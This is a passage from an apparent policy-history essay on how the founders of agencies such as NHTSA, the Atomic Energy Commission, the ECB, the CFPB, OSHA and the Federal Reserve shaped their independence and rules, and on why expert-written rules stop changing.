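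The announcement credits the standards with too much. The study behind it, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), separates what the standards required from what manufacturers did voluntarily, and attributes 63 per cent of the benefits to the requirements. Mashaw and Harfst would attribute even less to them because, they point out, manufacturers had introduced every one of the life-saving car technologies before a standard required it. But some of this action was not entirely voluntary. In autumn 1966, three of the four big American manufacturers introduced energy-absorbing steering columns on their 1967 models. The government's purchasing list applied to those models, and senators at Ribicoff's hearings had already pressed the manufacturers to make the listed devices standard.

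Deaths of vehicle occupants fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. NHTSA estimates that without any of the safety technologies the 2012 rate would have been 1.96. Most of the decline therefore came from other causes, such as better roads, less drunk driving and better trauma care. But the technologies still cut the 2012 rate by more than half, so Haddon was right that designers could make crashes much less deadly.

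His preference for passive protection fared worse. Between 1960 and 2012, by NHTSA's estimates, seat belts saved about 330,000 lives and airbags about 43,000. The comparison is a little unfair to airbags, which arrived late because their opponents delayed them, but the founders had misjudged belts. Nader wrote in 1965 that the seat belt should have been "rendered obsolete by the early fifties", and for years the evidence supported him, because few people wore one. That changed after 1984, when states began to make belt use compulsory. NHTSA found that these laws brought the largest gains of all. The founders had compared devices that people must choose to use with devices that work automatically, and had given too little thought to belt use that the police could enforce. Many opponents of the airbag rule had argued for belt laws as the alternative, and so helped to correct the founders' mistake.

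An agency can neglect a harm that its founder described in print. Haddon wrote that the fronts of vehicles injured or killed about a third of a million Americans a year, and he urged readers to look at the next car they passed and ask what shape they would choose if they knew it was going to hit them. The first standards protected people inside the vehicle. In 2024 a federal standard to protect pedestrians' heads from car bonnets was still only a proposal. Car buyers and car makers take part in disputes over safety standards, but the people a car will one day hit do not know who they are and have no reason to organise.

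### The Atomic Energy Commission

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic research and punished breaches of secrecy severely. Scientists from the wartime bomb laboratories formed local associations to oppose it, joined them into a national federation and went to Washington to lobby. Senator Brien McMahon took up their cause. Two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, drafted most of his rival bill, and the physicist Edward Condon advised his committee. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of atomic energy to a commission of five civilians.

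The scientists had asked for civilian control, free exchange of basic research, and eventually international control of the bomb. They got civilian control, with a committee of officers attached to the commission as a concession to the military. They did not get free exchange of research. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress replaced a section of the bill called "Dissemination of Information" with one called "Control of Information", and allowed the death penalty for the worst offences. International control failed at the United Nations.

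The scientists campaigned against the dangers of an arms race and military secrecy, and gave little attention to reactor accidents. That gap mattered little at first, because the 1946 Act gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel and the reactors that made it, so there was no private industry to regulate. The scientists did recognize the risk once they had a role inside the commission. In 1947 the commission set up a reactor safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller, which recommended keeping large reactors far from towns.

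The scientists were a weaker founding network than Haddon's circle. Only one of the first five commissioners was a scientist, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer. The scientists had influence mainly through a General Advisory Committee, chaired from 1947 to 1952 by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled it.

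Oppenheimer was still a consultant to the commission when it suspended his security clearance in December 1953, citing his past association with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a long hearing, the commissioners voted four to one on 29 June 1954 to revoke the clearance, one day before his contract expired. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented. The government voided the decision in 2022. The commissioners could remove any adviser the same way, since advising on secret work required a clearance. Unlike Haddon and Claybrook, who had run their agency, the physicists held advisory posts that depended on the commission's trust.

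Two months after the vote, Congress rewrote the commission's mandate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) summarises the act as charging the commission with developing a nuclear power industry that was both economically viable and safe. The push came from President Eisenhower, who had just proposed "atoms for peace", and from members of Congress who wanted private industry in the field. Some scientists were also enthusiastic about civilian power, but in 1947 Oppenheimer's committee had doubted that reactors could replace much of the country's existing power supply within twenty years. The scientists had not campaigned for one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress would probably have combined the two roles even if Oppenheimer had kept his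 clearance.

The double mandate put the commission's duties in conflict, because every safety requirement raised the price of the product it was supposed to launch, and every licence it refused set back its own programme. A dispute in Michigan showed the effect within two years. In June 1956 the commission's reactor safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure that the Fermi reactor, a novel design planned near Detroit, would be safe at that site. The commission kept the report from the public and approved construction in August. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisers' role in law and requiring the commission to publish their reports. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.

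Weingast looks to Congress, rather than the wording of the Act, for an explanation. In his model, an agency serves whichever groups reward its overseers in Congress, and until the late 1960s only the nuclear industry cared. The model fits the later period well. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 30 in 1967. Then environmental groups began to contest licences, and Congress stopped siding wholly with the industry. The model fits the Fermi case less well, because in 1956 there was barely an industry to capture the commission. The commission was protecting its own programme, as the 1954 Act encouraged it to do.

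The commission also read its duty to protect health and safety narrowly. Physicists had taught it to think of nuclear harm as radiation, and it declined to consider anything else, including the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers. In 1969 a federal appeals court agreed that the statute required no more. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act soon afterwards, and in the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971 another court held that the commission had to weigh the full environmental effects of each new plant. Weingast notes that Congress could have exempted the commission but chose not to.

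The Atomic Energy Commission had a double mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, but it tightened its safety rules, so the mandate did not always favour the builders. By its own estimate, safety and environmental changes between 1971 and 1973 added $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a typical large plant, when plants ordered in 1965 had cost about $240 per kilowatt in total. But few critics still trusted it to judge reactors that it had spent twenty years promoting. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate energy research administration. The regulatory staff moved to the new regulator and kept their rules and habits. Five years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced how the regulator worked.

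## Do founders make agencies more independent?

The governor of Illinois dismissed Florence Kelley without needing a new law, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission with a single act. Founders can guard against such endings by giving an agency's head a fixed term, keeping its budget out of opponents' control, or writing its duties into a text that is hard to amend. Political scientists have two main explanations of why founders do this. Terry Moe of Stanford University thinks they are protecting the agency from their opponents. Others think politicians are protecting it from themselves, so that people will believe their promises. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fits the first explanation, and the European Central Bank (ECB) mostly fits the second.

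### Moe's argument

Moe made his argument in a 1989 chapter on American bureaucracy and extended it in later work. de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes the main passages. The argument has five steps:

1. A group that wins power can design an agency, but it does not own what it creates. Whoever holds office next inherits the agency and may legally redirect it or run it down.
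2. Elections are uncertain, so founders must expect their opponents to inherit the agency at some point.
3. Founders therefore protect the agency while they can. They write detailed duties into the statute, hire professionals who will guard their own autonomy, limit political oversight, place the agency in a friendly part of government, and give the courts a larger role in its decisions.
4. These protections also bind the founders and their friends, who can no longer adapt the agency freely. Founders end up with designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone".
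5. The protections last, because a new American law must get past both chambers of Congress and the president, and a minority can often block it.

The last step does not hold in parliamentary systems. Moe and Michael Caldwell pointed out that one majority controls both the government and the legislature in these systems, so the next majority can repeal the protections.

A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how founders might weigh the cost. The table gives the value of an agency to its founders.

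| | Friends in power | Opponents in power |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected agency** | 100 | 20 |
| **Protected agency** | 70 | 60 |

Let *p* be the founders' chance of losing power. On average, the unprotected agency is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 100 − 80*p*, and the protected agency is worth 70(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 70 − 10*p*. Protection is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Founders with a 20 per cent chance of losing power should leave the agency unprotected, which gives them 84 rather than 68. If the chance is 80 per cent, they should protect it, which gives them 62 rather than 36.

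De Figueiredo built a theory around differences in these odds, which Moe paid little attention to. If one party wins four elections in five, it has little reason to protect its agencies, while its rival has a strong reason to do so whenever it holds office. He therefore expects only the weaker party to build protected agencies where elections are predictable. His models also cover repeated elections between the same parties, which the toy example leaves out. Evenly matched parties can sometimes leave their agencies unprotected, because each spares the other's agencies in the hope of getting the same treatment later. Moe's argument that uncertainty leads founders to protect their agencies doesn't allow for this cooperation.

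Opponents usually help design an agency too. According to Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, graduate students' notes on Moe's 1989 chapter, Moe expected opponents to bargain for easy access for politicians and for procedures that let companies appeal and delay. Presidents then add their own controls. An agency's opponents, rather than its founders, may therefore be responsible for its clumsy structure. Moe cited the Consumer Product Safety Commission as an example, and thought both sides had used its structure as a weapon.

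### The rival account

Central banks are the standard example of using independence to make a promise believable. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to break its word before an election, because cheap credit can produce a short boom. Businesses and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without much of the boom. If the government hands control of interest rates to a bank that ministers cannot instruct, people have more reason to believe the promise. Dunlop (2010), in *Epistemic communities and two goals of delegation*, cites Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, for the principle that an agent who only follows instructions adds nothing to the credibility of whoever gives them.

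The same reasoning can apply to ordinary agencies. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* summarises Murray Horn's version, in which interest groups offer legislators less support for a law that the next legislature may gut, so legislators protect the agency to make the law worth more to those groups.

In Moe's account, a government that feels sure of staying in power would not bother to protect an agency, but in the rival account it might. A believable promise could make the protected agency worth more than 100 even under a friendly government, and protection would then be worthwhile at any value of *p*. Britain's Labour Party won a majority of 179 seats in May 1997 and gave the Bank of England control of interest rates five days after the election. Labour had little reason to fear losing office soon, but it had to convince investors that it would keep inflation down.

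Moe objects that such theories treat an agency as a bargain that benefits everyone who made it and neglect the people who lost. A company cannot walk away from a statute as it can from a bad contract. Moe accepts that founders make bargains among themselves, so the two accounts are partly compatible. The main difference is that Moe expects an attack from the losers as soon as they win an election, while under the rival account it would come from the founders' own side when the promise becomes inconvenient.

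Independence may also be less persuasive than the rival account implies. Dunlop compared two groups of scientists who advised the European Commission on growth hormones in beef. She found no support for her expectation that the more autonomous group would give the policy more credibility. Credibility depended more on whether the experts' values matched the public's.

### Do protected agencies last longer?

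Both accounts assume that protections last, but nobody had tested this properly until the political scientist David Lewis collected the data. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) covers 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 (59 per cent) had been terminated by the end of 1997.

Founders are right to worry about elections. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that an agency's risk of being terminated rose by about 67 per cent when the president was from a different party than the president at its founding. The risk more than tripled when control of both the White House and Congress switched parties.

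Protection from political control seems to help agencies survive. By Lewis's estimates, an agency outside the White House's normal budget review had close to a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 20 per cent for other agencies. The chance was about 35 per cent for agencies whose heads had fixed terms and 25 per cent for those whose heads did not, but this difference passed only a lenient statistical test. Agencies required to balance their appointees between the parties were more than twice as likely to last fifty years as those that were not. Agencies created by statute had a chance 20 to 30 percentage points higher than those created by executive order or a similar act. The US AI Safety Institute, which began inside the Commerce Department, was created without a statute.

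The budget result is the largest of these, but it is hard to interpret. Only 39 agencies were exempt from normal review, and they included Amtrak and the Congressional Research Service, which differ from most agencies in far more than their budgets. Congress may also protect agencies it already values, which might have survived anyway. Lewis controlled for an agency's function and for divided government when it was created, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. He thinks protected agencies survive longer because they stay closer to what moderate members of Congress want, but he had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume they do.

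Survival is also a crude measure of founders' success. Lewis counted four narcotics agencies as having ended when the government merged them into the stronger Drug Enforcement Administration, but his measure would count an agency with an empty office as surviving. Fixed terms don't guarantee independence in practice either. Lewis cites a study which found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through new appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms.

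Protecting an agency from political control makes governing harder for those who take office later. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways, because transport should be "no political football". As president he complained that transport policy was fragmented, and he came to support a single department. By 1960, James Landis had changed his mind in much the same way.

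### Central bankers write their own statute

In June 1988 the leaders of the European Community's twelve countries asked a committee under Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, to propose steps towards monetary union. Twelve of its seventeen members were the governors of the national central banks. Another was Alexandre Lamfalussy, head of the Bank for International Settlements, and the Italian central banker Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa was one of the committee's two secretaries. The leaders had already chosen the goal, so in Zarkin's terms the governors were formulators rather than initiators.

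The committee's report of April 1989 recommended a European system of central banks that would pursue stable prices and take no orders from governments. The governors' standing committee, under Karl Otto Pöhl of the German Bundesbank, then drafted a statute and sent it to the governments in late 1990. Most of the draft went into a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, which the governments signed in February 1992.

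Several of the drafters later ran what they had designed. Lamfalussy became the first president of the European Monetary Institute, the ECB's forerunner, in 1994. Wim Duisenberg, who had sat on the Delors Committee as governor of the Dutch central bank, succeeded him in 1997 and became the first president of the ECB in 1998. Padoa-Schioppa joined its first Executive Board.

Unlike Kelley and her inspectors, the governors had a personal stake in the result. Many of them answered to finance ministers at home, and the treaty required every country that adopted the euro to make its national central bank independent too. France did so in 1993. The governors sincerely believed that political control causes inflation, and economists at the time largely agreed, but the rule they wrote also freed them from their own ministers.

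Elected leaders accepted the governors' design mainly for the reason the rival account suggests. Germany would give up the mark only for a bank at least as independent as the Bundesbank. Italy and France had weaker records on inflation and could expect to borrow more cheaply if investors believed the promise of low inflation. None of these leaders was trying to keep a domestic opponent from controlling the bank. Moe's argument describes the governors better, because they had a brief opportunity to write the rules and made them hard for later politicians to change.

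The treaty makes price stability the bank's primary objective. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger stable prices. US law gives the Federal Reserve goals for both employment and prices and does not rank them. The treaty leaves the definition of price stability to the bank, which in 1998 chose inflation below 2 per cent and in 2021 changed this to a target of 2 per cent. The treaty also forbids the bank to lend directly to governments.

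The European Central Bank's formal independence is among the strongest anywhere. Members of its Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them. The bank has its own budget and may not take instructions from governments or EU institutions. Its mandate can change only if every member state agrees to a treaty amendment and ratifies it. The treaties require few other bodies to be independent, but data protection authorities are among them.

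These protections did not keep politics out of appointments. In May 1998 French President Jacques Chirac insisted on his own candidate, Jean-Claude Trichet, and Duisenberg announced he would not serve his full term. Trichet succeeded him in 2003. Protection against dismissal has worked better. Latvia barred its central bank governor from his duties in 2018 during a bribery investigation, but the Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence.

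### The lawsuits over bond buying

The founders had designed the bank to resist governments that wanted easy money, and they gave much less thought to a panic in the market for government debt. Such a panic came after 2010, when investors feared that Greece, Italy and other countries might default or leave the euro. In September 2012 the bank announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled countries without a fixed limit if they accepted conditions on their economic policy. Borrowing costs fell, and the bank never had to use the programme. In 2015 it began buying bonds, mainly government bonds, under a different programme to raise inflation that had fallen too low. By 2020 it held more than €2 trillion of government bonds under that programme.

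The mandate was hard to amend, so opponents argued that the bank had broken it. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative Bavarian politician, and others asked Germany's Constitutional Court to rule that the 2012 plan was economic policy, which the treaty leaves to governments, and a disguised way of financing those governments. The German judges shared many of these doubts but referred the case to the Court of Justice, which upheld the plan in 2015. The German judges accepted that ruling in 2016.

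In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court rejected the European court's approval of the ECB's later bond-buying programme. It held that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the side effects on savers, house prices and other matters, and that the European court's reasoning was too weak to bind Germany. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB supplied the missing justification. The ECB released documents to the German government and parliament, which both said they were satisfied, and the purchases never stopped.

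The German court saw the bank's independence as a reason to control it more closely. Voters cannot correct the bank through their governments, the judges argued, so courts must make sure that it stays within its mandate. This demand is reasonable, but a national court that enforces it may itself put outside pressure on the bank.

The European Central Bank also became independent of some of its founders. In October 2019 a group of former central bankers, including Otmar Issing, the bank's first chief economist, published a memorandum attacking its easy-money policy. Jacques de Larosière, who had sat on the Delors Committee as governor of the Bank of France, endorsed their assessment. The bank's protections shielded the officials then in office, even though they disagreed with many of the people who had arranged those protections.

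### Elizabeth Warren's bureau

In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who studied bankruptcy, published *Unsafe at Any Rate*, an article named after Ralph Nader's book on cars. She argued that federal rules kept dangerous toasters out of shops but let lenders sell mortgages that were likely to cost families their homes. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Moe had used as an example of bad design.

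The 2008 financial crisis created an opening for Warren's proposal. In June 2009 the Obama administration proposed a consumer agency with a five-member board. The Senate's version, under Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, instead created a bureau inside the Federal Reserve with a single director, and it became law in July 2010. The single director was therefore not Warren's idea, although her critics later treated the whole structure as hers.

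The law gave the director a five-year term and let the president dismiss him or her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bureau's money came from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's annual spending bills. Each year the director could request whatever the bureau reasonably needed, up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or about $600 million before adjustment for inflation. Opponents won some concessions, as Moe would expect. A council of other financial regulators could overturn the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote, and the law exempted most car dealers from the bureau's authority.

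The timing also fits Moe's account, since the Democrats lost the House of Representatives four months after the law passed. In September 2010 Obama appointed Warren as a special adviser to set up the bureau, and she hired much of its first staff. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the budget, so the protections were under attack before the bureau opened that July. Obama passed over Warren and nominated Richard Cordray, whom she had hired to run enforcement. The Senate did not confirm him until 2013.

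### When opponents ran the bureau

Cordray resigned in November 2017, and President Trump put his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, in charge. Mulvaney had opposed the bureau in Congress. In January 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. The arrangement that prevented Congress from cutting off the bureau's funding still allowed its director to do so.

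In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissing the bureau's director. Seila Law, a California debt-relief firm, had refused to give the bureau documents, arguing that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. The Trump administration and Kathleen Kraninger, whom Trump had appointed as director, agreed with the firm about the director's protection, so the Court had to appoint an outside lawyer to defend the law. In *Seila Law v. CFPB*, it ruled five to four that Congress could not protect a single director with so much executive power from dismissal by the president. It left the rest of the bureau intact.

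Warren's allies were the first to benefit from the president's new power to dismiss the bureau's director at will. Under the original law Kraninger could have stayed until December 2023, but President Biden asked her to resign on his first day in office, and she did. He replaced her with Rohit Chopra, who had worked with Warren to set up the bureau. In February 2025 Trump used the same power to dismiss Chopra.

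Trade groups for payday lenders challenged the funding in court, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to approve an agency's money more directly. A federal appeals court agreed with them in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress needs only to pass a law that identifies a source of money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it.

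The bureau came under attack again after that victory. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting head in February 2025, told staff to stop work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve. That July, Republicans in Congress cut the bureau's funding limit from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could draw only on the profits of the Federal Reserve, which had been making losses since 2022. A federal judge rejected the argument, and Vought requested money in January 2026.

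The administration had also tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). A judge blocked the mass dismissals in March 2025. A year later the administration proposed a smaller cut, and on 19 June 2026 an appeals court refused to let it proceed immediately. Reuters put the planned cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining staff, probably because they counted from different starting points.

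In July the bureau and its union agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, and a judge approved the agreement (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The nominee, Brian Johnson, was a former Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term (Heltman 2026, *CFPB director nomination hearing*). He told senators that he had an "open mind" about how many staff the bureau needed (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

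Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over (Berry 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). On 17 September the Senate Banking Committee sent Johnson's nomination to the full Senate on a party-line vote (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). State governments had meanwhile begun to take over some of the bureau's work by expanding their own enforcement (Wolak 2026, *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure*).

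### Which protections held

The CFPB's separate funding protected it from hostile majorities in Congress for fourteen years, and the ECB's treaty has so far protected it from every government. Neither protection helps much if an opponent takes over the agency itself. That is much easier at the CFPB, where a new American president can replace the only director, who controls the agency's budget requests, lawsuits and legal defence. The ECB's main decisions belong to a council of six board members and the governors of all the euro countries' central banks, so no single election can change most of the council.

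Recent events make it doubtful that a board like the one Obama first proposed would have slowed a takeover. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the model for Warren's proposal, while their lawsuit continued. The members had fixed terms and legal protection against dismissal without cause.

In 2025 and 2026, the CFPB's founding statute did more than any other protection to save its staff's jobs. Because Congress had created the bureau by law and given it a list of duties, the union and its allies could argue in court that officials may not close it on their own. This is consistent with Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute last longer. But the statute could not make the bureau bring cases, and Lewis's method would still have counted the bureau as a survivor throughout.

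Strong protections can also weaken one another. In *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court said that the CFPB's separate funding made its single director a greater threat to presidential control. Lenders then challenged the funding in the next major lawsuit. Founders should therefore consider the chance that a court will remove a protection. In the toy example, suppose the protected agency has an even chance of losing its protection once opponents take over. The agency's value to its founders under opponents then falls from 60 to 40, and protection is worthwhile only if their chance of losing power exceeds 60 per cent, up from 43. Democrats in 2010 might still have chosen protection, since they lost the House within four months and the White House in 2016.

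## Why do expert-written rules stop changing?

Terry Moe warned that founders who protect an agency from their opponents also limit their own freedom to adapt it. An agency's rules can similarly outlast the knowledge behind them. The text may be so hard to amend that officials who know a rule is out of date cannot change it. Or the staff may share a doctrine, a settled belief about what causes harm and what prevents it, and see nothing to change. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask whether the staff would change the rule if they could. Officials who enforce the American limits on chemicals in workplace air would rewrite most of them. Many officials of the early Federal Reserve would have kept their rule, and they had more legal freedom than they used. By contrast, the scientists who wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA research began to loosen them within three years.

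### Four legal forms

Legal texts differ in how many people must agree before they change.

| Form | Who must agree to a change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | Every member state | The European Central Bank's duty to keep prices stable |
| **Statute** | Both houses of Congress and usually the president | The Federal Reserve's original limits on lending |
| **Regulation** | The agency, which must consult the public and give reasons that survive a lawsuit | Exposure limits for workplace chemicals |
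| **Guideline** | The head of the agency, usually on the advice of a committee | The 1976 rules for recombinant DNA research |

This order roughly ranks how hard rules are to change, but it doesn't predict how long a change will take. Congress took only about a year to ban the ignition interlock by statute, while some American workplace regulations have lasted more than fifty years even though almost everyone concerned wants to replace them. What a reformer has to prove and who will sue can matter more than the number of signatures required.

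Founders can also write a rule's goal into law and let the agency set the number, as the European treaty does by setting the goal of stable prices and leaving the numerical target to the European Central Bank. Numbers usually become outdated sooner than goals, whether they specify a solvent concentration, the 14 days for which British law lets researchers grow a human embryo, or the computing power at which some AI laws begin to apply.

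### The hygienists' list of 1968

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists, publishes a list of "threshold limit values", the concentrations in air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The Department of Labor applied the 1968 list to federal contractors. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 led to a new agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and gave it two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards without a hearing. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), about 400 of the limits it adopted in 1971 came from the ACGIH list and about 25 from the American Standards Association.

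The hygienists were only partly a founding network, because they wrote most of the exposure limits but did not control the agency that enforced them. OSHA notes that ACGIH does not want its values used as legal standards, because they are based only on health and not on cost or feasibility. The list was also not purely the work of disinterested scientists. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, two critics of ACGIH, reported in 1988 that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the values for 104 substances.

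Congress expected OSHA to keep improving these first limits, but made changing them much harder than adopting them. To change a limit, OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments, hold a public hearing if anyone requests one, and support the result with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agencies face. The Supreme Court added another requirement in 1980, when it rejected a cut in the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had shown that benzene causes leukaemia, but not that workers ran a *significant* risk at 10 parts per million. The justices suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would be significant and one in a billion would not. OSHA did not have to meet any of these requirements when it adopted the first limits.

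### One rule for 428 substances

By 1988 OSHA had issued 24 rules for individual substances. At that pace, it would have needed about three centuries to deal with another 428, so it tried to deal with them all at once, using the hygienists' 1987–88 list to decide which substances to include. The rule of January 1989 lowered the limits for 212 substances and set first limits for 164 more. Of the remaining 52 limits, it raised one and left the rest unchanged (OSHA, 1993). The agency had discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms, and it estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

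Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence too thin. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued because it thought the procedure produced limits that were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court agreed with both that OSHA had cut corners. The opinion, in Justia's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, allows the agency to put many substances in one rule, but only if the limit for each can stand by itself. For every substance, OSHA had to:

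1. estimate the risk to workers at the existing limit and explain why it was significant;
2. show that the new limit would remove that risk or substantially reduce it;
3. show that the industries affected could meet the new limit, both technically and financially.

The judges found little of this in the rule. OSHA had set a limit for bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, based on what appeared to be one study, in which animals suffered almost no effects at several times the permitted level. It had cited no study for vegetable oil mist. It had often applied a safety factor, setting the limit well below the lowest harmful dose, without explaining how it chose the factor. Other limits were too lenient. OSHA itself estimated that the new limit for vinyl bromide would still allow 40 extra deaths among every 1,000 workers exposed over their working lives. The agency said it had lacked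 the time and resources for a closer analysis. It had also argued that its past victories in court entitled it to say less about each chemical, which the judges thought showed "more than a touch of hubris".

The court had a good legal case, since the benzene ruling already required OSHA to find a significant risk. Its remedy is harder to defend, because it struck down the whole rule when the parties had challenged only 23 of the limits. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO, which had brought one of the lawsuits, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate" and that the unchallenged limits should have stayed in force. Workers went back to the 1971 limits, for which OSHA had made no findings of significant risk.

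### Hexane at 500 parts per million

Hexane is a solvent that can damage the nerves of the hands and feet, beginning with numbness and sometimes progressing to weakness in the arms and legs. The 1971 limit is 500 parts per million, averaged over a working day. The 1989 rule would have cut it to 50. NIOSH's *n-HEXANE* reproduces OSHA's reasons, which included studies that had found nerve damage at 210 parts per million, less than half the legal limit. OSHA had much better evidence for hexane than for bismuth telluride, but it still did not estimate how many workers would fall ill.

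The federal limit for workplace exposure to n-hexane is still 500 ppm, while ACGIH recommends 50 ppm, according to OSHA's *HEXANE (N-HEXANE)*. NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, also recommends 50 ppm in *n-Hexane*. An employer can therefore expose workers to ten times the level that specialists advise without breaking the federal limit.

Most of the other limits have not changed either. The Department of Labor reported in *OSHA launches national dialogue on hazardous chemical exposures and permissible exposure limits* (2014) that 95 per cent had not changed since 1971. By OSHA's count, only 16 substances have received new limits through the full procedure since 1970, which leaves roughly 400 of the original 425 limits in place.

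OSHA tried again in 1995, on a smaller scale. It narrowed a list of 60 substances to 20 and then to seven, and spent several years studying the risks and costs, but it issued no rule. Exposure to some of the seven had fallen in the meantime, and others would have needed more analysis than the agency had the resources to do.

OSHA openly calls many of its limits outdated and publishes stricter ones beside them for employers to consider, so staff doctrine does not explain the lack of change. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, also endorsed revision in a 2011 letter, and in 2012 members of the main professional society for industrial hygiene ranked it as their top policy priority. Meanwhile, ACGIH has kept revising its own list. In spring 2026 it adopted values for several substances, including nitric acid, and had proposed a change for carbon monoxide (ACGIH, 2026).

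Governments can update limits of this kind, as California has. OSHA's *Toluene* gives a federal limit of 200 parts per million for toluene, another common solvent, and a California limit of 10, which the state set in 2012. ACGIH's value is 20. The federal figure came from a 1967 document of the standards association, according to OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*. The freeze therefore affected limits from both expert groups whose numbers Congress had allowed into law.

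### Real bills at the Federal Reserve

The United States had no central bank in 1907, when a panic closed many banks and left others short of cash. Paul Warburg, a German-born New York banker, had published a reform plan earlier that year, and his ideas later shaped a bill that Senator Nelson Aldrich introduced. Democrats disliked the bill because it concentrated power in one national institution. After the 1912 election, President Woodrow Wilson turned to Representative Carter Glass. According to the Cato Institute, Glass enlisted the economist H. Parker Willis, and the two settled on a system of regional banks. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913.

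Both experts then took posts in the new system. According to Collier's *Chicago Ph.D. alumnus and Columbia professor of banking Henry Parker Willis*, Willis was the Federal Reserve Board's first secretary from 1914 to 1918 and its director of research until 1922. Warburg sat on the Board until 1918. They disagreed for years about who deserved credit for the Act, and Warburg eventually printed it beside Aldrich's bill to show how much the two texts had in common.

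They disagreed less about the principle that became known as the *real-bills doctrine*. It holds that banks should lend only against short-term commercial paper, meaning promises to pay that arise from the production or sale of actual goods. A mill borrows for 90 days to buy cotton, sells the cloth and repays the loan. New money appears when new goods are on the way and disappears when someone buys them, so in theory there is never too much or too little money. The Minneapolis Fed's *Paul Warburg's Crusade to Establish a Central Bank in the United States* describes Warburg's own plan as partly based on this idea.

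The British economist Henry Thornton had found the flaw in the real bills doctrine in 1802. The size of a commercial loan depends on prices as well as on the quantity of goods. A merchant who buys 1,000 bushels of wheat needs $1,000 when wheat costs a dollar a bushel and $500 when it costs 50 cents. A central bank that follows the doctrine therefore creates more money when prices rise and less when they fall, which pushes prices further in the same direction.

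The doctrine sets *M* = *kPQ*, where *M* is the amount of money, *P* the price level, *Q* the quantity of goods and *k* a constant. But total spending already satisfies *MV* = *PQ*, where *V* is the speed at which money changes hands. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels *P*, so the rule is compatible with any price level.

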